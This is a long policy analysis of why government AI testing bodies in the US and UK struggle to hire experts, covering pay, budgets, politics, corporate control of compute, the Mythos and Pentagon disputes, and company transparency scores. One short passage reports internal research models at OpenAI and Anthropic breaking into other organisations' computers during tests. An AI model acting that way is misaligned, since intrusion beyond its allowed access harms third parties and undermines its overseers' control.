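People who give up money to work for the public usually want the work to matter, and the US centre's purpose has been unclear. In January 2026 Kratsios told Congress that the centre should concentrate on technical standards, NIST's traditional speciality, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. By July he was stressing model testing. The June order had set up a new process for examining models before release, and some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that it gave a new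 group work the centre was already doing. A White House national security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left the centre out. Gold Eagle, a government programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws, also left the centre out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Kupor's agency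 oversees most of the hiring rules that slow recruitment, so the group could in principle help the centre find staff. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter of national security and executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

The centre's place in this structure is informal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. For now, a job candidate cannot easily find out whom the centre works for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, questions what government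 testing is for if the companies are setting up internal evaluations and hiring their own outside firms.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who halted the centre's public assessments in June. The halt was supposed to apply while agencies carried out the new order, but five months later Associated Press reported that publication had still not resumed. This hurts researchers' careers as well as the public, because researchers build their reputations on published work. Researchers with two years of results that nobody outside government can read have little to show their next employer.

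### Britain and the United States as a test

The UK institute's top advertised salary is £145,000, or roughly $190,000, which is close to the American ceiling of $197,200. Both are far below company pay. If pay alone decided whether experts joined, the two bodies should have similar difficulty recruiting them. The table compares the two, using figures from Mint, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Transformer and Associated Press.

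| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million (nearly $90 million) | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a two-year loan |
| Further money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | A bill would authorise $20 million a year |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Senior people from AI companies | Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind), Jade Leung (OpenAI) | Paul Christiano (OpenAI); Collin Burns (Anthropic), out within days |
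| Leadership | Interim director, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, from September 2025 | Two directors gone between April and July 2026, and an acting director since |
| Publication | Publishes research and free testing software | Officials stopped its model assessments in June 2026 |

The UK institute has built a larger team than the US centre at about the same top salary, and its results are more visible. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US centre. This comparison may be unfair to the US centre, which could be passing its findings privately to the companies or to security agencies. Still, the British record suggests that a government can recruit capable evaluators without coming close to company pay.

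Most of the difference in size could come from the budget. If the US centre spent its entire $10 million appropriation on salaries at the ceiling, it could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for their pensions, computing or travel. Congress has given it the same amount for three years, while the price of talent and computing has risen sharply. The budget limits how many people the centre can employ, however many want to work there, so some of its apparent failure to attract experts is really a lack of funded jobs.

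The UK institute also has up to twice the US centre's budget per employee, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It can spend some of that money on equipment and outside research that make its jobs more attractive. Its funding is more predictable too. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at its current rate of spending, while the US centre depends on Congress for funding every year. If the British government spread the new £120 million over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by about 60%.

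British politics have also been more favorable to the institute. Labour kept it when they replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its staff can expect someone in power to read their work. The institute has had an interim director too, but one change of leadership doesn't seem to have disrupted it much.

Britain's institute has more money, better access to computing, steadier political support and looser nationality rules, and any of these could explain why it has done better. These advantages probably also share a cause, since a government that cares about testing AI will both fund the testers and leave them alone. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the politics.

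The two pay gaps also differ somewhat. Fewer employers in London than in San Francisco can offer an AI researcher several hundred thousand a year, so £145,000 may compare better with a typical candidate's next best offer than $197,200 does. Pay may still matter in Britain despite its success. The institute's large skills allowance suggests that the government doubted it could hire specialists on normal civil service pay. If the institute had been able to pay OpenAI's salaries, it might have recruited people who build frontier models as well as people who test them.

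The US centre can also be compared with itself over time, since its politics have changed while its pay scale and appropriation have barely moved. Associated Press reports that the centre has lost people but gives no number. If most of them left after April 2026, that would suggest the upheaval drove them out. But company pay was also rising steeply in those months as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, so even this comparison would not isolate the effect of politics.

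The EU AI Office shows that a public body can fill its posts on modest pay, but not that it can fill them with people who understand frontier models in depth. In 2024 the European Commission planned for about 140 staff at the office, and by 2025 it counted more than 125, a large number for the field. The office pays less than the UK institute and can rarely hire from outside the EU, but it offers recruits legal authority over the companies, a permanent mandate and an employer that no single election can abolish. Its headcount is a poor guide to its technical strength, because the total includes lawyers, economists, policy officers and administrators, and only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety.

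Together, the three cases show that lower pay alone does not explain why governments lack experts. Consistent with these cases, pay probably matters most for the small group of people with recent experience building frontier models, and less for the larger group who can design and run tests.

### Recruiting without matching company pay

#### The 2023–24 talent surge

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge", a campaign to bring AI specialists into federal agencies on existing pay scales. The government set up a single website for applications and held job fairs with on-the-spot interviews. It also expanded direct hire and allowed temporary appointments of up to four years. In the first month, applications for AI jobs at the government's technology recruitment programmes were on average 288% higher than in earlier periods. At some programmes they rose by 600% to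 2,000%.

Interest continued into 2024, when applications for AI-related roles from January to March were twice as high as in comparable periods of the previous two years. Two fellowship schemes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, received more than 2,500 applications for such roles within two weeks of the order, and expected to hire 114 technologists of all kinds that year. The US Digital Service, a team of senior technologists in the president's office, drew 3,109 applicants and had hired 23 of them, fewer than 1%, by the time of the progress report.

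These numbers are strong evidence that some people with technical skills will work for a government salary. Many people applied, and agencies rejected or had no post for most of them. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI-related roles, but they reported needing over 350 more. The Executive Office of the President had an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, but the same report shows that the shortage persisted while many people were applying.

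The surge is much weaker evidence about the people who could test a frontier model. Its definition of AI talent included product managers, lawyers, economists and recruiters alongside engineers. Only 507 of the Digital Service's 3,109 applicants had AI or related expertise, and it is unclear how many had worked on a large model. A fourfold rise in applications could have included only a handful of people whom an AI company would have paid $500,000. The campaign also lacked a control group. It began less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, when interest in AI was rising everywhere, so some applicants might have applied anyway.

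The surge also did not last long. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the order behind it and converted the Digital Service into part of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. Specialists who had joined for the mission found that it had changed, which may make the next recruitment campaign harder even if the salaries are better.

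#### Short tours of duty

A short tour of duty reduces the total income an engineer gives up to work in government, even if the salary stays the same. An engineer who earns $100,000 a year less in government loses $200,000 over two years, but millions over a whole career. In December 2025 the federal personnel agency started the US Tech Force on this principle, aiming to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two years. It advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, which is generous for young engineers by federal standards. Most of the planned work concerns the government's own software and use of AI, so even filling every position might not produce many evaluators of frontier models.

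Short tours bring in a steady flow of newcomers who keep an agency current, which matters in AI because knowledge of how companies train models goes out of date quickly. But slow procedures shorten the useful part of a tour. If an evaluator on a two-year tour waits six months for a clearance, a quarter of the tour has passed before the classified work begins. The agency must also replace half its visitors every year, and it loses what they have learned about the government's side of the job. Many will return to the companies they have been examining, which raises questions about their independence.

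#### Rosters for a crisis

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes going further and leaving most experts in their current jobs. A National AI Reserve Corps would keep a list of specialists from companies, universities and non-profit groups who already held clearances and could start work within days of an emergency. Agencies could also sign contracts in advance with experts who would be paid only if called. The institute outlines seven crises that might require such a corps within two to five years, including AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a model to design a biological agent. It concludes that the government has some capable teams, but they are small and overstretched, and most of the relevant expertise is outside government.

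A roster makes company salaries almost irrelevant because its members keep their usual jobs. It could give the government rare skills for a few weeks, but not the routine testing that might reveal a problem before it became a crisis. It might also fail in an emergency involving a leading company's model, because that company would want to keep its best people and the government would have reason to doubt the impartiality of anyone the company sent.

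### The bill to put the US centre into law

A president's administration created the US centre, and another administration could abolish it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a graduate degree in AI, argued at the hearing in January that it was unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own agency. On 18 June 2026 he introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to give the centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name in three years.

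The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on hiring, job grades and pay. Their salaries could reach the Vice President's official rate, about $290,000. Hiring all 15 at that rate would cost about $4.4 million a year, only $1.4 million more than paying them at the present ceiling. The department would also have to report to Congress each year on any staff shortages and ways to fill them, including fellowships and temporary transfers.

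The exemption could eventually provide better evidence about pay than any comparison between countries. If the centre quickly filled the 15 special posts with people from AI companies while its ordinary vacancies stayed open, pay would look like a serious obstacle. But the special posts would also be exempt from the slow hiring procedure, which could also explain the result.

The bill would do less about politics. It would require Commerce to appoint a director within three months and would give that director a place in White House discussions of AI policy, which the centre has lacked. But it would not protect the director from dismissal, so the events of April 2026 could happen again. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations, but may not feel free to make that choice if the administration can remove them. The centre would still have no power to regulate, and this section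 of law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present appropriation, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte has called the amount insufficient and expects the centre to need close to $100 million, the figure in an earlier and much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered one amendment to raise the total to $100 million and another to remove the limit on technical experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer attributes the low figure to House rules, which prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

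By mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped to combine it with the committee's other AI bills for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the new majority's members want to act on AI but have not settled how.

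## Why frontier systems are developed in companies

In 2019 the US government owned the world's most powerful AI supercomputer, but it produced no rival to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that later led to ChatGPT. The government's machine, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, the leading type at the time. By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and Microsoft had built it a machine with about 10,000 graphics chips, less than half as many as Summit had.

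Companies develop frontier AI because they have people who know how to train large models, compute to train them on, and capital they can commit years before it earns anything. In 2019 the US government had the chips, but it had designed its Summit supercomputer for many kinds of science and had no team trying to build a large language model. Since then it has also fallen behind on compute and capital. Higher government salaries would directly address only the shortage of people.

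### Who owns the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public record of the change. It covers AI supercomputers operating between 2019 and early 2025 that had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading machine at the time, identified from company announcements, public rankings and news reports. It classes each by owner as private, public (a government or university) or mixed. A private project counts as mixed if a government paid for more than a quarter of it. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

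The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single large addition could shift these percentages. The trend is unlikely to be wrong, though, because governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do. Most of the missing systems are probably private, which would make the true public share even lower.

Public computing power grew quickly throughout this period, but private computing power grew faster. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains the dataset, estimates that public systems grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 34-fold over six years, while private ones grew 2.7-fold a year. In March 2025 the strongest known public machine was El Capitan, which the US government built mainly for nuclear weapons research. It had 22% of the computing power of Colossus, the largest known company machine, which belonged to Musk's xAI. El Capitan cost about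 $600 million and Colossus about $7 billion.

Newer figures show ownership becoming even more concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures do not include an updated public share. For Nvidia chips, the most widely used kind, Epoch AI estimates each company's holdings from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' investment spending.

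The three largest AI data centres in November 2026 all served companies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Musk's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI infers these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

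OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic 1.19 million, with a plausible range for Anthropic of 842,000 to 1.72 million. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, so Anthropic had the use of about 27 times as much computing power. A government could also rent computing power, but it would need the money to pay for it. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can already be too expensive for academic researchers.

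### Where the researchers went

Companies were hiring a growing share of AI researchers well before they owned most of the computing power. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in the journal *Science* that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put the share at 40.9% in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022.

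If the two sets of figures are comparable, the share nearly doubled between 2004 and 2011. Scarce compute cannot explain this early rise, because researchers did not yet need vast numbers of chips. Higher pay, the data that internet companies held, and a limited supply of university posts could explain it.

The next stage began in 2012, when a team won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, with a neural network trained on graphics chips. Few people in the field had expected the method to do so well, so Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated its success as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on subjects the method had hardly affected. They used the second group to estimate how publishing at the AI conferences would have developed without the breakthrough.

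The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate predicted, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published 5 fewer.

The best universities gained almost as much as the companies did. This suggests that companies did not gain mainly by hiring academics away, since the best universities employ the people companies most want and would have suffered most. One likely reason both gained is that they worked together, with the companies supplying chips and data and the universities supplying trained scientists. Universities without such partners fell behind. Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of the papers' wording also links the divide to deep learning, the branch of AI that needs the most computing power.

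The study cannot fully separate the effect of compute from that of pay, because the 2012 breakthrough made AI researchers more valuable and chips more important at the same time. A count of conference papers is also weak evidence of who can build the largest models. Ahmed and Wahed cite a separate finding that large companies recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about 12 a year, although with each departure a university also lost the students that person would have trained.

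The shift from universities to companies was sharper for models than for papers. Universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. The 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Notable models include small, specialised ones that a university can afford to train. At the frontier, the companies' share is close to 100%.

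Researchers who have joined a leading company now have strong reasons to stay. Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, estimated that about 96% of Anthropic's staff held stock worth more than $1 million at the November offer price, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. Hill.com's chief executive, Andrew Benson, described Anthropic's staff turnover as very low.

### How people, compute and capital reinforce one another

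*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cumulative advantage. Access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. Ambitious researchers add to the advantage because they want to work where they can run the largest experiments, and their work improves the next model.

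Anthropic's accounts show this cycle. The company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion computing bill went to serving customers, while at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so sales to customers now cover the whole computing bill, including the work on future models.

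In 2025 Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations, including $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Shareholders accepted the loss of about $8 billion because they expected to own part of a company worth far more. A public laboratory would have to ask a legislature to cover the same loss, and the legislature would have no shares to sell if the work succeeded.

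Capital also lets companies secure chips ahead of other buyers. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent for equipment from the chip company Broadcom over five years, at least $114.5 billion to Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036. It can leave these contracts only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier. American agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Congress funds the US centre a year at a time, so the centre could not sign a contract like these even with a far larger budget.

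OpenAI's history is good evidence that skilled researchers alone were not enough to develop frontier systems. Its founders set it up as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, and it hired some of the best researchers in the field. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting talented people. It already had the expertise to build frontier models, but it could not raise that much money as a non-profit.

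The cycle may eventually slow. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing faster than the world total has grown because other users still hold much of the supply. Once the leading developers use most of it, their computing can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres, and the industry is already investing close to $1 trillion a year.

AI models have also begun to do some of the researchers' work. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 this internal use, valued at customer prices, exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Customer prices are well above the cost of running the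 model, so the comparison exaggerates what Anthropic gives up. Each version of Claude helps to build the next, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to complete this loop. A government that hired the same researchers would have to buy such help from a company, and would usually get it only after the company's own staff had been using it for some time.

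### What 200 researchers at company rates would cost

If a government paid 200 AI researchers as much as a leading company does, it would spend about $257 million a year, based on Hale's figure of about $107,000 a month for each Anthropic employee.

That figure is probably too low, because it omits the stock units that Anthropic did not record in its accounts until the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts their remaining cost at $23.7 billion over about 2.1 years. This adds roughly $2.1 million per employee per year and raises the annual cost of 200 people to about $680 million. The table compares both figures with the cost of computing, using Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic and the construction and equipment costs in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

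| Item | Cost | Multiple of the $257 million wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers at the US federal pay ceiling, one year | $39 million | 0.15 |
| 200 at Anthropic's recorded average cost, one year | $257 million | 1 |
| The same, with the unrecorded stock units | About $680 million | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, one year at the rate of early 2026 | At least $11.9 billion | 46 |
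| OpenAI's Abilene data centre, as of November 2026 | $31.2 billion | 121 |
| The New Carlisle data centre, as of October 2026 | $39.3 billion | 153 |

The rent Anthropic pays for computing already covers the machines, so adding the cost of a data centre would count them twice. A government would either rent computing for about $12 billion a year or build its own data centre. Spread over five years, New Carlisle would cost $7.9 billion a year before electricity and maintenance. The 200 researchers would cost between 2% and 9% as much as the computing they needed, depending on the figures used.

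Raising those 200 salaries from the federal ceiling to Anthropic's recorded average would cost $218 million a year. The same money would pay for about a week of Anthropic's training, research and internal computing.

Two objections to this calculation have some merit. The first is that the few people who lead the training of frontier models are paid far more than an average employee. Altman said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million. Two hundred bonuses of that size would cost $20 billion, half the price of New Carlisle. Nobody has made that many such offers, but a government that wanted only the most sought-after researchers would have to pay billions of dollars in wages.

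The other objection is that 200 people may be too few. Anthropic employs about 5,300, and its recorded personnel costs are around $6.8 billion a year. Including stock units, the total is about $18 billion, almost exactly what it was spending on all its computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic covers most of that total with shares, but a government would have to pay in cash.

Pay can explain much of why researchers moved to companies, particularly before 2012, but it explains little of why frontier models are built there today. If every government had matched company salaries in 2020, companies would still have had the investors, the customers and the long-term chip contracts, and many researchers would have joined them to use the chips.

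Given the same figures, a shortage of public examiners is harder to excuse. A wage bill of $257 million is about 26 times the US centre's annual appropriation but small for a national government, and examining a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

### The government as a customer

Governments that do not build frontier models have to buy them. Buying gives an agency some influence over a company, but it also lets the company set terms and can make the agency dependent on a product that other officials are supposed to examine. Two American disputes in 2026 illustrate this.

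#### The cyber defence agency without Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to the public and gave it to selected organisations instead. On 21 April Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks, power plants and civilian government networks, did not have the model, although some other agencies were already using it. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

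Federal officials then discussed putting CISA in charge of using Mythos to scan agencies' networks for weaknesses, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). In June, agency technology chiefs were complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). CISA received full access around 10 June, at least seven weeks after others in government, but still had no clear guidance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

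By early July, soon after CISA got Mythos, one of its teams was using the model to check government software and had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*.

Nobody could use Mythos in April without Anthropic's agreement, so a private company had some control over which parts of the government could access a technology that affects national security. But the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, was using the model that month. Anthropic's control made a delay possible, and the government's own choices probably did much to determine which agency had to wait.

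CISA was in a weak position at the time because it had been through deep staff cuts and the president distrusted it. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who said the president associates CISA with an official who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Higher salaries would not have solved the access problem or the political one.

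#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 the two fell out over terms of use, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic would not remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the designation in March.

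The government's first argument was about accountability. Voters can remove the civilian leaders to whom military commanders answer, but not Anthropic's managers, whom nobody elected. On this view, Congress and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add restrictions of its own. The government also argued that Anthropic could influence how its models behave once the military relied on them, and that this was a security risk in itself. That argument depends partly on the gap in expertise, because the risk would be smaller if the Pentagon could reliably check each version of the model for changes.

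Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said the law had not caught up with this, so "any lawful purpose" would permit more than most Americans expect. The company also maintained that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for particular uses, and that the government was punishing Anthropic for saying so publicly.

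The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the government issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

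The government has good reason to object that a sales contract is a poor place to settle the limits of autonomous warfare, but its remedy, blacklisting Anthropic, is harder to defend. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from another, and the Pentagon had other AI companies to choose from. The NSA also used Mythos from April despite the blacklisting. This weakens the claim that Anthropic's products are too risky to rely on, though an agency might accept a risk in a controlled test that it would refuse in a weapon.

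Anthropic wanted to limit how the government used Claude, and the Pentagon wanted to limit Anthropic's power over the military. Neither was arguing mainly about whether outsiders could check the model. A private company's refusal may sometimes protect the public from its own government, but the public cannot vote on the company's terms or stop the company from changing them.

The sums involved also suggest that the government has little influence as a customer. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, that would have been about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The government had far more effect when it used its legal powers. Its June export controls took Fable, the public version of Mythos, offline worldwide until about the start of July.

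## What companies disclose about frontier systems and what they keep private

In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the mix of its training data and the computing needed to train it. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. It did describe tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons, which had no equivalent in the GPT-3 paper. Frontier work has therefore become harder to see in some respects and easier in others, so the premise that work inside companies is less visible may hold only for some kinds of information.

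### Who learns what

The table shows who usually receives six kinds of information from the leading American companies in late 2026.

| Information | The public | Regulators and other officials | Hired or invited evaluators | Usually nobody outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad categories, and a summary under EU law | Technical documentation, if the EU AI Office asks | Very little | Exact sources and proportions |
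| Compute | Outside estimates, and total spending at listed companies | The amount behind each model, if the AI Office asks | Very little | How a company divides it between projects |
| Capabilities | Test scores at release | Results of national security tests | Use of the model, often before release | Tests the company ran and did not report |
| Safeguards | A general description and some results | Fuller descriptions, mainly in the EU | Sometimes a chance to attack them | Detection rules and many known weaknesses |
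| Incidents | Whatever companies, victims or journalists reveal | Reports of the most serious cases | Incidents in tests they helped to run | Minor cases, and those nobody has noticed |
| Models used only inside the company | Occasional mentions | Risk summaries, in California | Sometimes early access | Most of their abilities and uses |

Outsiders can partly make up for missing information about compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. Researchers can still estimate training compute, much as Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, but datasets leave no such trace. The public also knows what Anthropic spends on computing. The company had kept this private until it published a prospectus,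 which securities law requires in order to protect investors.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. The public learned of two, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, in the summer of 2026 because they had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI attributed most of the activity in its incident to an internal research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an unreleased research model.

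### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies tell the public is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The newest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, and it covers frontier models as well as weaker ones. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

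The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. For each of the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled a report from public information. An AI agent helped with the search, and people checked what it found. The researchers then scored the reports and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices or disclose more.

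Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on what they disclose about their models, and the average was just under 41. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models and what effect that use has. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Midjourney and Mistral scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

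Companies did better on capabilities and risks, since most publish test results. But they often did not publish enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may be recalling answers instead of working them out, so readers cannot tell how well a high score reflects the model's ability.

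#### How much transparency has fallen

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 (to 31) and OpenAI by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost six or fewer. Some of the decline comes from changes to the test. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could have lost points even if it published the same information as the year before.

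The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they publish new information in the process. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the fall in its score.

Some companies also became less open in ways that do not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 came late (Stanford University, 2025). Transparency probably fell in 2025, though by less than the 17-point drop suggests.

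The total also weights every indicator equally. A company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, so a score of 40 does not mean the public knows 40% of what matters. This edition came out in December 2025, just before California's disclosure law took effect, so it may understate what companies publish now.

#### Whether private ownership explains the secrecy

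IBM's score weakens the argument that companies inevitably keep their work hidden. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far better than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because corporate customers ask about copyright and data protection before they sign. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it rather than on industry-wide incentives.

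IBM does not compete at the frontier, however, and has fewer secrets that a rival would want. The five leading companies that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid embarrassment but gain little from being very open. That fits the premise better, at least for the companies that public bodies most need to examine.

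A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential open-weight developers in the index, scored 30 on average. Outsiders can test their models freely but learn little about the training data.

### Whether companies publish less research

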